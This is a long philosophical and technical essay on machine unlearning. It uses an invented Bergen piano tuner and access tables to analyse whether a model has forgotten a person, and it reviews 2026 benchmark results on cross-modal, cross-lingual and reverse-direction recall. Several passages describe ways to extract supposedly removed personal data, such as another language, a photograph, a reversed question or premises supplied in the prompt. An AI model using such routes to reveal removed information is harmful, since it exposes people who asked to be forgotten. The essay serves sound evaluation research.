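*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) gives a more precise version, in which each row contains a probability function. A crossword solver looking at four blanks followed by "MT" has one row for when "dreamt" is on her mind and another for when it is not. The function in the first row, P₁, gives a high probability to "dreamt" being an English word with that spelling, and the function in the second, P₂, gives it a low one. In condition c, a rational person does whatever has the highest expected utility according to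 P_c. Standard decision theory describes an agent whose table has only one row.

Elga and Rayo think Frege's modes of presentation serve the same purpose, since we can treat a proposition under a mode of presentation as a proposition paired with a condition in which someone might access it. They also extend the tables to know-how, such as a cyclist's ability to make turns that she cannot correctly describe.

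### A table for Ilse Maren

Applied to an AI system, an elicitation condition becomes an access route. Write A(r) for the batch of information available by route r. (This A has nothing to do with the training procedure A in the retraining standard.) If i is a piece of information that the system could once deliver by route r, the system has forgotten i by that route when

i ∉ A(r).

It has forgotten i over a set of routes S when

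i ∉ A(r) for every r in S.

Suppose a developer responds to Ilse's letter with a filter that blocks every question containing "Ilse Maren" and removes the name from every answer. The entries below are invented and list only what the system adds to what the user supplied.

| Route r | A(r) before | A(r) after |
|---|---|---|
| Name: "Ilse Maren" | Tunes pianos in Bergen; trades as Nordtone; went bankrupt in 2009 | Nothing |
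| Face: a photograph without a caption | Name, Ilse Maren; tunes pianos in Bergen | Tunes pianos in Bergen |
| Trade name: "Nordtone" | Owner's name, Ilse Maren; owner went bankrupt in 2009 | Owner went bankrupt in 2009 |
| Description: "the Bergen piano tuner who went bankrupt in 2009" | Name, Ilse Maren; trades as Nordtone | Trades as Nordtone |
| Relation: "Jonas Maren's sister" | Name, Ilse Maren; went bankrupt in 2009 | Went bankrupt in 2009 |

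Before the change, users could learn of the connection between Ilse and the bankruptcy by every route except her face. In the description row, the user mentions the bankruptcy and the system names the business, so the user still learns that the owner of Nordtone went bankrupt.

After the change, the system has forgotten i by name, but three of the five routes still lead to it. The filter does stop a stranger with a photograph of Ilse from getting her name from the system, which may matter a good deal to her. The developer has roughly done what she asked if she wanted the name reading, but on the person reading it has closed one route out of four.

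Quine's treatment of Ralph suggests why the person reading is so demanding. He thought that, in general, someone who believes something under one description thereby believes it of the person. If the same is true of a system, it has i of Ilse if i is in A(r) for at least one route r, so it lacks i of her only if i is in A(r) for no route. Elga and Rayo say instead that someone believes a thing when their table predicts enough of the behaviour we associate with believing it, so a system that revealed the bankruptcy only in reply to one contorted question might no longer count as believing it happened. That may be a sensible way to use the word "believe", but Ilse needs the stricter test, because a lender could learn of the bankruptcy through a single route.

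A table also records details that "partly forgotten" leaves out. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat man without a beard. Their second witness picks out thin men without beards but helps draw a fat man with one. Both are confused about whether the culprit had a beard, but they will act differently. In the same way, one system might reveal the bankruptcy only to people who type Ilse's name, and another only to people who type "Nordtone". Both have partly forgotten her, but the first will harm her with a bank that has her legal name on a loan application, and the second with a customer who has just found her website.

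Kripke would deny that the table, with some rows full and others empty, settles whether the system knows Ilse. He conceded that one can describe Pierre completely by listing which sentences he accepts, but said that this leaves open whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. The developer can still act on Ilse's letter without settling whether the system knows her, if Ilse can say which rows she wants emptied.

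### How finely to divide the routes

"Ilse Maren", "Maren, Ilse" and "ilse maren" could share one row of the table or each have their own. Elga and Rayo want the conditions fine enough to capture as much of the subject's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description of it. If every prompt had its own row, the table would only list prompts and answers, and nobody could use it to predict the answer to a new prompt. Elga and Rayo also allow that different theoretical purposes may call for different tables, and they leave open whether one "super table" could combine them.

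For removal requests, the right way to divide names into rows can depend on what the developer does. Before the change, the three spellings probably led to the same answers, so one row was enough. A crude filter that matches only "Ilse Maren" would make their answers differ, and a tester who kept them in one row would miss what "Maren, Ilse" still brings up. So it is not safe to reuse a table drawn up before the change.

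The condition also has to include how much time and computing power the system may use. Elga and Rayo compare accessible information to a book that a shop can send out quickly, whether from its warehouse or by printing it on demand. Information can likewise be accessible without the system having stored it in advance. But *immediately* is vague for a system that can work on a question for an hour before it answers. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, a recent critique of their approach, treats the available time and computing power as part of the condition, which seems right. The same question may need separate rows for a ten-second limit and a one-hour limit.

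No list of routes can be complete. Any fact the system holds about Ilse can go into a description of her. Ten facts can be combined in 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 ways, and many of these combinations will fit only her, though some will fit other people too. Each description can also be written in any language the system handles, and Pierre's case shows that a translation may not behave like the original. A developer also could not reduce them all to a few basic descriptions that contain no names. "The Bergen piano tuner" relies on the name "Bergen", just as Pierre's description of London relied on "England". Kripke knew of no convincing reason to think that one can eliminate such words and still pick out a single thing.

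A tester can therefore establish that i is missing from A(r) for every route r on a finite list. A claim about all routes needs other evidence, for instance that the developer retrained the model without any text about her. But to find all of that text, the developer would first have needed to know every name used for her.

### What belongs in a single row

In the 2021 version of the theory, the probabilities in each row have to be coherent. If A₁ entails A₂, A₂ must be at least as probable as A₁, and so on along any chain of entailments:

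P(A₁) ≤ P(A₂) ≤ … ≤ P(Aₙ).

If a row respects every easy step in a proof, it also respects the inference from the first line to the last, even if that inference is very hard to see. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, call this the problem of local omniscience. Someone who has a few premises and rules of inference in mind together would have to know everything that follows from them.

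Elga and Rayo could avoid this by dividing the mind so finely that the premises and rules never share a row. Bjerring and Tang reply that the theory then could not predict even the simplest reasoning. It would not guarantee that someone who believes that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, will conclude that Rome has many fountains. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, adds that people can typically combine two or three relevant facts but not seven or eight, and that the fragmentation models he knows of do not account for this.

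I think the objection succeeds against the full theory, but the Ilse table can avoid it. Its batches only list what the system delivers, and no rule adds the consequences. The row for Jonas's sister could therefore contain several facts that together imply another fact without containing that one. But the table then no longer explains rational action, which Elga and Rayo wanted to explain, and we have to test separately whether the system can work out the missing fact.

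### Does the table describe the system or only its answers?

Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that talk of fragments only redescribes the behaviour it is supposed to explain. In Norby's example, a man called Magellan believes that Apple Street runs north to south, that Banana Street runs east to west, and that the two streets are parallel. He has never noticed the inconsistency because he has never brought all three beliefs to mind at once. A fragmentationist says that these beliefs belong to different fragments, which are active on different occasions. But as far as Norby can see, a fragment being active can only mean that its beliefs are guiding what the person does. If so, the theory amounts to the claim that Magellan is disposed to act as if the streets are parallel when he is disposed to act as if they are parallel.

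One could make the theory informative by adding the conditions in which people remember things. For example, someone who cannot name the capital of Oregon may be able to after seeing the letters "Sal". But Norby says that the research on memory then provides the explanation, and the fragments add nothing to it. *Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind* similarly concludes that where fragmentation seems to explain a conflict between someone's attitudes, the explanation actually comes from the notion of access.

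Elga and Rayo have a partial reply. They think a table explains in a modest sense, by showing that many separate pieces of behaviour follow one pattern. They do not claim that its rows correspond to parts of the mind, just as decision theorists can assign probabilities to a person's beliefs without saying how the brain stores them. A table also lets us compare minds that work differently. In their example, two aliens in a bar might have the same information in the same condition although their minds have nothing else in common. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan (2021) defends the wider research programme but grants that philosophers have yet to work out how to construct such models and how to judge whether a fragmented believer is rational.

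This reply is enough for comparing AI systems. Testers can put the same questions to a filtered model, a model with altered parameters and a model that never saw Ilse's name, which are a little like the drinkers in that bar. But Norby is right that the table does not explain the answers. If someone asks why the system no longer mentions the bankruptcy when a user types her name, "because it isn't in A(name)" only repeats the observation. The explanation is the filter, which matters because anyone who runs the model without it will see the bankruptcy mentioned again. A tester can add a row for the system with its filter off, but only if they know there is a filter.

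### Is the information simply in the system or not?

A simpler view is that information is either in a system or not, and routes matter only for getting it out. The two telephone books contain the same entries, and burning the reverse one would leave every number in the other. On this view, the developer in Ilse's case has made the bankruptcy harder to reach but has not made the system forget anything.

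Several of Elga and Rayo's critics hold something close to this about people. Schwarz says that a chess player who overlooks an obvious checkmate has a problem of access rather than ignorance, because the player already knew every fact a friend would use to explain it. The player failed to retrieve those facts in the form the move required, perhaps because they were badly indexed. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* argues that limits on how a system processes information can explain all cases of limited access, without dividing the system's beliefs into separate states.

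The paper takes its main example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. A machine receives two whole numbers. Component A detects whether the first is odd or even, and component B does the same for the second. Together, their results determine whether the sum is odd or even, but no output of the machine depends on the sum until someone adds a component C, which compares the results from A and B. Once C controls the output, the machine reports whether the sum is even. It can no longer report whether A's number is even, because C gives the same output for two even numbers as for two odd ones. Component A still registers whether its number is even, but a table of the machine's answers would not show this.

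So an access table can be empty while the system still holds the information, as the single-neuron experiment by Yona and colleagues suggested for facts about famous people. Ilse therefore can't be sure the bankruptcy is gone just by testing what users can get out of the system.

But anyone who holds the simpler view has to explain what it means for a system to contain information. Before anyone added C, the machine already contained everything needed to work out whether the sum was even. If that is enough, a model contains the information that Ilse went bankrupt whenever it contains facts from which someone could work it out, and a developer could never finish removing it. If some component must already register the information, we need to explain how anyone could tell that it does. An engineer could attach a wire to component A, or activate a neuron, and see what comes out. That is another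 route, but only someone with access to the system's internals can use it.

The two views therefore disagree less about Ilse's system than they seem to. Anyone who holds the simpler view still needs to try routes to find out what is there, and anyone who uses a table should include routes through the parameters as well as routes that start with a question. If all five rows in Ilse's table were empty, she would have good evidence about what a lender could learn by asking the chatbot in those ways, but much weaker evidence about what someone could get from a copy of its parameters.

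## When a model is made to forget a person, what can it still recognise?

In 2026 several research groups came close to drawing up an access table for a real Ilse. They took models that could state certain facts about a person or thing, applied an unlearning method, and then asked for the same facts by name, by picture, in another language or in the reverse direction. Of these groups, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the widest range of ways to query a model about a person. For *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, they built IDUnlearn-Bench, a set of test questions for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text.

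### Sixty invented people

The benchmark describes 60 fictional people. Each has 25 recorded attributes, such as a nationality, an address and an ID number, and about 24 images: six of the face, four of fingerprints, and 14 documents and other pictures. The face photographs vary in pose, clothing and lighting, so a model has to learn the face and not just one picture of it.

Sun and colleagues first trained each model on 10,050 direct questions and answers about these people. One asks for Anna Schmidt's ID number, and another shows her face and asks who she is. They then applied an unlearning method to the material on one person or on five, with everybody else as the retain set. Finally they put 4,860 test questions to the model, 81 for each person, in four families:

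- Attribute access (42 questions per person) starts from a name, a face or a fingerprint and asks for a fact.
- Identity access (22 questions) starts from a fact, a document or an image and asks whose it is. Half of these questions use masked documents or other indirect evidence.
- Identity binding (8 questions) shows two images, such as two photographs of one face, and asks whether they belong to the same person.
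- Identity reconstruction (9 questions) requires the model to combine clues, for example to name someone's friend and use an attribute to tell which friend the question means.

A lender who types Ilse's name uses attribute access. A creditor who has only an insolvency case number needs identity access. A customer who compares the portrait on Nordtone's website with an old newspaper photograph needs binding, and anyone who asks about Jonas Maren's sister relies on reconstruction.

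Sun and colleagues tried seven unlearning methods on six models with between 2 and 13 billion parameters. Many of the methods had very little effect. With four of the seven methods, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-4B still answered more than 86% of the attribute questions about the five people it was supposed to forget.

MMUnlearner did better. It compares how strongly each parameter affects the forget set and the retain set, and changes only a selection of them:

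θ ← θ − η (m ⊙ ∇L).

Here θ stands for the parameters, ∇L for the change that unlearning requires and η for the size of the step. The mask m is a list of ones and zeros that sets which parameters can change. The table gives the results on Qwen3-VL-4B for the version that alters only the language part of the model.

| Questions | Five people: untrained model | Five people: after learning | Five people: after unlearning | Other 55 people: after learning | Other 55 people: after unlearning |
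|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute access | 10.48% | 98.57% | 44.76% | 100.00% | 93.68% |
| Identity access | 20.91% | 70.00% | 49.09% | 72.81% | 69.50% |
| Identity binding | 0.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 82.05% | 81.59% |
| Identity reconstruction | 24.44% | 71.11% | 75.56% | 71.92% | 66.26% |

The model's recall on the attribute questions fell by more than half, with little harm to what it says about anyone else. But it still matched every pair of images, and its reconstruction score went up. A developer who tested only the attribute questions would miss those last two results. Sun and colleagues conclude that existing methods make a model forget information about a person but not the person.

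Reconstruction rose by only two correct answers, though, from 32 to 34 out of 45 (nine questions for each of five people). It is safer to say that reconstruction did not fall.

### What a model scores when it has never met them

Most of these scores should be judged against the model's score before it learned about the five people, rather than against zero. At that point, Qwen3-VL-4B already answered about a tenth of the attribute questions, a fifth of the identity questions and a quarter of the reconstruction questions correctly. Some documents may show the name that the question asks for, and some answers are easy to guess. By this measure, unlearning removed about 61% of the attribute recall and 43% of the identity access that the model had gained from training.

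Guessing also explains why some attributes seem hard to remove. Across the versions of MMUnlearner, models could still give a person's medication by at least one route in 98.67% of cases, but their ID number in only 30.67%. For 41 of the 60 people the correct medication is "None", so a model can get it right without knowing whom the question is about. Gender survived in 100% of cases, but the scoring rule may have raised that figure. It accepts any reply that contains the reference answer, so "female" passes when the reference is "male".

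A better comparison than the untrained model would be a model that has learned about the other 55 people and never about these five, as the retraining standard requires. It would probably score higher than the untrained model, because it would have learned the usual form of the answers and the most common values. Sun and colleagues trained such a model as a reference for one of their seven methods, but their results do not include its scores.

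At least one of the published baselines also looks wrong. The smallest Qwen model's untrained reconstruction score on the retained people is 26.77% when the researchers set aside five people and 56.69% when they set aside one, although almost all the retained people are the same. If the higher figure is right, some of the reconstruction ability that the model seemed to keep after unlearning was there before it had learned about anyone.

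Feng, Xu and colleagues show in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations put substantial new information into the model, in effect re-teaching it during the test, and that results vary a good deal between tasks. A high score after unlearning may therefore come partly from information the test supplied.

### A model that says yes

The binding scores need the most care to interpret because the right answer is always yes. The two images in every binding question show the same person, so a model that always says yes scores 100%. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, answered yes to all 480 binding questions before it had learned about any of the 60 people. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the LLaVA models out of their conclusions about binding.

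Sun and colleagues conclude from the smallest Qwen model that reducing one privacy risk can increase another. After unlearning with each of the three versions of MMUnlearner, the model answered fewer questions about the attributes and identities of the five people, but its binding score for them rose from 42.50% to between 70.00% and 92.50%. However, the binding score for the other 55 people also rose, from 34.09% to between 54.32% and 74.32%. The simplest explanation is that unlearning made the model more likely to answer yes about anyone.

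That explanation does not work for Qwen3-VL-8B, where the language version of MMUnlearner raised the binding score for the five people from 65.00% to 77.50% while the score for everyone else fell from 52.27% to 30.23%. The rise is only five more answers out of 40, which is weak evidence, but it is not a general drift towards answering yes. Questions that pair photographs of two different people would settle this, but the benchmark has none.

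### Forgetting one person by forgetting everyone

Of the seven methods, R2MU brought the scores closest to those of the untrained model. On Qwen3-VL-4B, attribute recall for the five people dropped to 12.38%, binding to zero and reconstruction to 24.44%. But the method removed nearly everything the model had learned from the profiles. Attribute recall for the other 55 people, who had not asked to be forgotten, dropped from 100% to 9.09%.

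MMUnlearner can cause similar damage on a smaller scale. When Sun and colleagues used the language version to remove one person from Qwen3-VL-4B instead of five, the removal looked far more thorough. The model failed all eight binding questions and answered only one of the nine reconstruction questions correctly. But its attribute recall for the other 59 people fell from 99.88% to 68.64%, which a tester who asked only about the target would have missed.

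The same method came closer to forgetting a person on LLaVA-1.5-7B. It lowered reconstruction for the five people from 75.56% to 13.33% and identity access from 70.00% to 11.82%, and the model kept 94.46% attribute recall for the other 55. So the general claim that existing methods fail to remove the person is too strong, or at least depends on the model. But a LLaVA that had never been trained on these people scored 62.22% on the same reconstruction questions. The unlearned model therefore misses the retraining standard by scoring too low rather than too high. It may have learned to avoid certain answers, which would be suppression rather than removal.

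### Trying a second route

Sun and colleagues also counted how many attributes a model could still give from a person's name, face or fingerprint, including only those it had known before unlearning. After unlearning with the language version of MMUnlearner, the smallest Qwen model gave 24.64% of them from the name, 55.07% from the face and 40.58% from the fingerprint. It gave 71.01% from at least one of the three. The largest Qwen model gave less than 16% from each, but 24.64% from at least one.

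Ilse should therefore not accept an average over routes as an answer to her letter. The three scores on the smallest model average about 40%, but someone with her name, photograph and fingerprint could still extract nearly three-quarters of what the model had learned about her. Few people have her fingerprint, but a customer may well have her name and photograph.

Masking a document protects people less than one might expect. After unlearning with MMUnlearner, models still correctly answered 53.88% of the identity questions with explicit identifiers that they had answered correctly before, and 51.85% of those with masked or indirect evidence. Blacking out Ilse's name on the insolvency notice might not stop a model from connecting the rest of the page to her.

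### Asking the question backwards

Elga and Rayo's Jack could say where Beatrice Ogden lived but not who lived in 23-H. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues found the same asymmetry in language models. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions that started from B. GPT-4 correctly answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" only 33% of the time. Training a model to predict what follows "Tom Cruise's mother is" does not necessarily change what it predicts after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is". Models could reverse a statement when it appeared in the conversation, so the difficulty was with what they had learned in training.

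Unlearning can be lopsided in the same way. Sun and colleagues took pairs of people and attributes that a model had been able to match in both directions, and tested them again after the language version of MMUnlearner:

| Model | Still gives the attribute when asked about the person | Still gives the person when asked about the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 16.67% | 66.67% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 40.00% | 100.00% |
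| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.00% | 60.00% |

The samples cover only five people, but the gap is wide on all three models. One likely reason is that the unlearning material consisted of direct questions about each person, most of which ask for an attribute, so most of the training targeted the link from person to attribute. This doesn't fully explain the results, because LLaVA-1.5-7B showed the opposite pattern. After unlearning, it could not get from attribute to person for any pair, but it could still get from person to attribute for 20% of them.

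A tester checking whether a model has forgotten Ilse's bankruptcy would naturally ask "Did Ilse Maren ever go bankrupt?" On the Qwen models, "Which Bergen piano tuner went bankrupt in 2009?" would have revealed more. The tester cannot know in advance which of the two questions a given model will still answer.

### From a name to a picture

Invented people are convenient for experiments, but a model learns about them in one short burst of extra training. In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead used 250 real subjects, including people, landmarks, films and organisations, that two families of models could already recognise both by name and from a picture. They collected facts about these subjects from the public database Wikidata and turned each fact into a pair of questions. For example, one question asks where Taylor Swift was born, and the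 other shows her picture and asks where the person in the image was born.

They then ran the unlearning with one form and tested with both. They tested with different pictures from those used for unlearning, so a model could not pass merely by avoiding one particular image. The figures below are the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B after negative preference optimisation, which lowers the probability of the correct answer relative to the original model. Of the methods in this study, it suppressed the most.

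| | Question gives the name | Question shows a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| After unlearning with names | 49.8% | 71.0% |
| After unlearning with pictures | 62.9% | 45.2% |

Unlearning with names cut accuracy by about 41% of its original value on named questions, but by only 14% on picture questions. Unlearning with pictures carried over better, cutting accuracy by 45% on picture questions and 26% on named ones. Liu and colleagues found this asymmetry with all four unlearning methods they tried.

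Their scores on what the model was meant to keep make the transfer from names to pictures look even worse. After unlearning with names, accuracy on picture questions fell by 11.6 points for the 250 targets and by 11.9 points for related people and things outside the forget set. The model had become somewhat worse at picture questions in general and had not selectively forgotten the targets when shown pictures. After unlearning with pictures, accuracy on questions that gave the name fell by 22.2 points for the targets and 12.5 points for the others, so at least some of that forgetting was selective.

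A developer who has used articles naming Ilse to make a model forget her therefore has no grounds for telling her that it can't recognise her face. However, the evidence comes from things famous enough for two families of models to recognise from a single picture. A model may never have learned to recognise a piano tuner's face, in which case there would be no such ability for the unlearning to miss.

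When Liu and colleagues merely rephrased the named questions, the model that had scored 49.8% after unlearning with names scored 55.6%. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) likewise reports that a model can appear to have forgotten information on standard tests but still produce it when questioned differently.

### From English to Hindi

A translated question can keep the same fact, person and direction, so it is a cleaner test of whether the route alone matters. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) translated TOFU, a widely used benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, from English into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese. Their version, cTOFU, also includes the Hindi and Chinese text written in Roman letters. They taught models about the invented authors, trained them to forget a tenth of those authors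 in one language, and tested them in the others. Later that year, in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), they used the results to argue that a test by one route cannot support a claim about privacy.

Their criterion for success comes from TOFU and compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the authors in question. For each question, a tester computes a truth ratio, which is roughly

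R = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a correct answer.

A model that knows the fact finds the correct answer much more likely, so R is small. Computing R for all the questions gives one set of numbers for each model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then measures the largest gap between the two sets,

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|,

where F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of each model's ratios that are no greater than x. From D and the number of questions it derives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. The unlearned model passes if p is above 0.1. (The January paper describes the comparison as one with the original model, but that cannot be right, since the original model would then match itself perfectly, and its p-values are around 10⁻¹⁵.)

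After unlearning in English, Meta's Llama 3 passed in English (p = 0.257), Italian (p = 0.249), Spanish (p = 0.197) and romanised Hindi (p = 0.174), but failed in Hindi script (p = 0.0396). After unlearning in Hindi script, it passed in that script (p = 0.154) but failed by a wider margin in English (p = 0.00165). Bad translations are unlikely to be the cause, because bilingual reviewers checked 400 items in each language and judged that 96.5% of those in Hindi script preserved the facts.

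The romanised version is telling because it gave the opposite result, even though the language and words are the same and only the letters differ.

But failing the test means only that the model's ratios differed detectably from those of a model that had never seen the authors. Damage can cause that too, so the failure doesn't show that the model still gave out the facts in Hindi. In the January experiments, gradient ascent, which makes the model worse at predicting the forget set, reduced Llama 3's usefulness to zero and gave it a p-value of about 10⁻²² in English. A model that damaged can hardly tell anyone anything, yet it fails the test by an enormous margin. Unlearning in English also lowered Llama 3's usefulness in Hindi script, from 0.41 to 0.28 on a scale that combines nine measures. And 0.0396 is much closer to passing than the model's starting value of about 10⁻¹⁶, so much of the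 forgetting may have carried over. Lizzo and Heck write that the information remains accessible by another route, but this criterion can't establish that.

A pass means only that the test found no clear difference, which is more likely when there are few questions. It also applies only to the kind of answer the questions ask for.

The January paper also compares seven methods and reports that only UNLEARN, Lizzo and Heck's own method, carried forgetting from one language to another. But on the three multilingual models in that comparison, the other six methods failed even when both the unlearning and the test were in English. They had no success to carry over to another language, so the comparison mostly shows how hard the criterion is to meet.

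### What languages share inside the model

UNLEARN works on the parameters directly. It trains a small set of changes T that captures the facts to be removed, and then subtracts from T whatever overlaps with related material that the model should keep. This leaves T′. The new parameters are

W′ = W − αT′ − (1 − α)T,

where W stands for the old parameters and α, between 0 and 1, sets how cautious the removal is. With α = 1, the method removes only what is specific to the target.

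Lizzo and Heck computed these changes separately for each language and found that they overlapped a good deal, so they split the changes into a part shared by all the languages and a remainder for each one. Removing the shared part made the model pass the forgetting test in every language while staying useful, and removing one language's remainder made it forget the facts only in that language.

It seems that the model needs both parts to answer in a given language. If so, one change to the parameters would make the model forget an author in every language Lizzo and Heck tested, and another would deliberately make it forget the author only in particular languages. This is encouraging for developers, but the evidence comes from one method and five languages. The model had also learned the facts, which were invented, in a short period of extra training, and Lizzo and Heck caution that a model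 may store personal information from its original training differently.

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B about fictitious authors from the TOFU dataset in one language, then made it forget 1% of them in the same or another language. A second model judged whether its answers agreed with the correct ones. Before unlearning, a model taught in English scored 93 out of 100 in English but only between 10 and 15 in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Failing to answer usefully in German after unlearning would therefore be very weak evidence of forgetting, because the model could hardly answer in German before.

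However, when the researchers asked the question in German and told the model to reply in English, its score rose by 61 points. The model could evidently work out whom the German question was about and find the fact, but could not put the answer into German. Unlike Kripke's Pierre, it could connect the two languages. An access table therefore needs to record the language of the reply as well as the language of the question.

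How far forgetting spread depended heavily on the two languages involved. The table shows some results for the two or so authors the model was supposed to forget, all in the language it had learned about them in.

| Model learned in | Unlearning in | Score before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 93 | −90 |
| English | German | 93 | −17 |
| German | English | 90 | −41 |
| Turkish | English | 99 | −55 |
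| Russian | English | 95 | −10 |
| Chinese | English | 82 | 0 |

Surprisingly, the model could answer only 11% of the questions in English, yet unlearning in English took away more than half of what it could say in Turkish. Xiang and colleagues suggest that questions in different languages lead to a common internal representation of the facts, and that unlearning interferes mainly with a later stage, where the model turns that representation into words. The model's internal states fit this account. For the same question, they looked much the same before and after unlearning in the early and middle layers, and differed mostly in the late ones. Xiang and colleagues take this as a sign that unlearning suppresses the facts rather than removing them, but they grant that similar internal states do not prove that the model is retrieving the same facts.

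The notice of Ilse's bankruptcy would be in Norwegian, which none of these experiments tested. The nearest language that Xiang and colleagues tried was German, in which the model kept more than half of its original score after unlearning in English. If a developer in California translated the notice and had the model unlearn the English version, the model might seem to have forgotten the bankruptcy when tested in English, while a bank in Bergen could still get the answer by asking in Norwegian.

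## If a system can work the facts out again, has it forgotten them?

Suppose the developer finds every statement of Ilse's bankruptcy, in every language, and the model loses them all. The model may still have learned from one newspaper article that Jonas Maren's sister went bankrupt in 2009, and from another that Jonas has only one sister, Ilse. Anyone who combines these two facts can work out that Ilse went bankrupt. Information is derivable if a system can work it out from what it holds or is given, without storing the information itself.

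### Storing a fact and being ready to infer it

Most people have never considered whether Ronald McDonald was president of the United States, but they would deny it at once if asked. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives this as an example of a tacit belief, whose content a person can easily derive from what they already believe. The philosopher Robert Audi argued in *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994) that we should be slower to call such things beliefs. He distinguished a dispositional belief, which a person already holds and only has to call to mind, from a disposition to believe, which is a readiness to form the belief when the question comes up.

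AI systems need one more category, because users give them premises. Let K be the facts the system stores, Ω(K) everything it can work out from them (including K), k the fact that Ilse went bankrupt, and p a premise a user types in.

- **Stored:** k ∈ K. The model learned from the insolvency notice that Ilse Maren went bankrupt, and it can repeat this. This is the counterpart of Audi's dispositional belief.
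- **Inferable:** k ∉ K, but k ∈ Ω(K). The model holds only the two facts about Jonas and his sister. When someone asks whether Ilse ever went bankrupt, it combines them. This resembles a disposition to believe.
- **Inferable with help:** k ∉ Ω(K), but k ∈ Ω(K ∪ {p}). The model knows that Jonas's sister went bankrupt but not what she is called. A user mentions that Jonas's only sister is Ilse, and the model draws the conclusion.

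From the outside, a model that has stored the fact that Ilse went bankrupt looks much like one that infers it, since both answer yes when asked. A developer could try to tell them apart by removing the fact that Ilse is Jonas's sister from the model. If the model still answers yes, its answer did not depend on that fact.

The distinction is less clear if a model does not store facts one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a view that minds represent the world more like a map than a list of sentences. Moving a mountain north on a map immediately changes its distance from the coast, without anyone inferring the new distance. If a model's parameters work partly like this, there may be no definite answer to whether it stores a particular fact or infers it. Some philosophers also think that what a person believes depends on how they are disposed to act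 and respond, and hardly at all on what is inside their head. On their view, there is about as much reason to say a model believes the bankruptcy happened if it reliably infers it as if it stores it. The developer still needs the distinction, because deleting the notice is enough only if the model can't infer the bankruptcy without it.

### What retraining leaves behind

A model meets the retraining standard if it behaves like one that never saw the forget set, but a model that never saw it may still infer what was in it. Liu mentions the simple case of fitting a line to points that already lie exactly on one. For the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), the fitted line is y = 2x. If the developer deletes the middle point and fits the line again, the result is still y = 2x, which gives 4 at x = 2. The original model therefore meets the retraining standard without any change, although it reproduces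 the deleted value exactly. Liu's point is that nobody auditing such a model can tell from it whether the developer ever removed the data.

Bogen and colleagues give three more realistic examples of models that, for different reasons, produce what their training data supposedly no longer contains.

The weakest case is the telephone number that a model might still produce after retraining without it. Norwegian numbers have eight digits, so if the model had only the information that Ilse's begins with 55, as many in Bergen do, a million numbers would still be possible. If it produced the right one by chance, that would not show anyone that the number was hers. The model could derive her number only if it had information that made the right digits more likely when a user asked for it, such as the number of the next telephone in the same workshop.

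The health example is harder to dismiss. A developer retrains a model without any of one person's data, but the training set still covers many people like them. A user then types in the person's address and some demographic details, and the model combines these with what it learned from the others to infer the person's state of health, even though the removal worked perfectly. The conclusion follows only with some probability, so Ω(K) would have to include likely conclusions as well as certain ones, and it is not obvious where to set the threshold. Even a wrong guess could harm the person if an insurer believed it.

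The third example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training set includes no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, yet when a user asks for "Mickey Mouse", the model can draw something that closely resembles him. This is not really a case of inference, because the training set contained licensed personal photographs in which the character appears, such as visitors' pictures from Disney World. A developer who had removed only the official images could find these photographs and add them to the forget set. In the health example, the developer had already removed every document about the patient, so expanding the forget set in this way would not have helped.

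### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, gave a name to what happens when a user puts forgotten knowledge back. If M is the original model, M′ the unlearned one and x a request that M′ should no longer be able to handle, ununlearning succeeds when

M(x) ≈ M′(prompt + x).

The prompt contains whatever explanation the model needs. This works because language models can learn a new concept or task from a description in the conversation, without changing their parameters.

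In their main example, a model builds its concepts out of simpler ones. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. The developer removes "tiger" perfectly, but a user can then tell the model that some cats are big and striped and ask about those, and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove "big" or "striped", and the model would no longer understand zebras. A model that had never encountered tigers would be just as easy to teach, so exact unlearning offers no protection. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs. They argue from examples and report no experiments, but their argument relies on an ability that people use whenever they explain something to a chatbot.

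They limit the argument to content that a developer wants to prohibit, such as instructions for weapons, and exclude privacy. That seems right, because someone can define a tiger using general concepts, but no amount of general knowledge about pianos, Bergen and insolvency implies that Ilse went bankrupt. A user who wants the model to "relearn" her bankruptcy has to supply the fact itself or something specific that leads to it.

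Ilse's concern is therefore how much the system adds to what it is given. If a lender pastes in the insolvency notice and asks whether she went bankrupt, the model only repeats information from the lender's own document. If the lender supplies the name of Jonas's sister and the model adds the bankruptcy, the model has disclosed it. Shumailov and colleagues' definition does not distinguish between these cases, and it also covers knowledge that the model never had.

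### Forgetting a fact along with its premises

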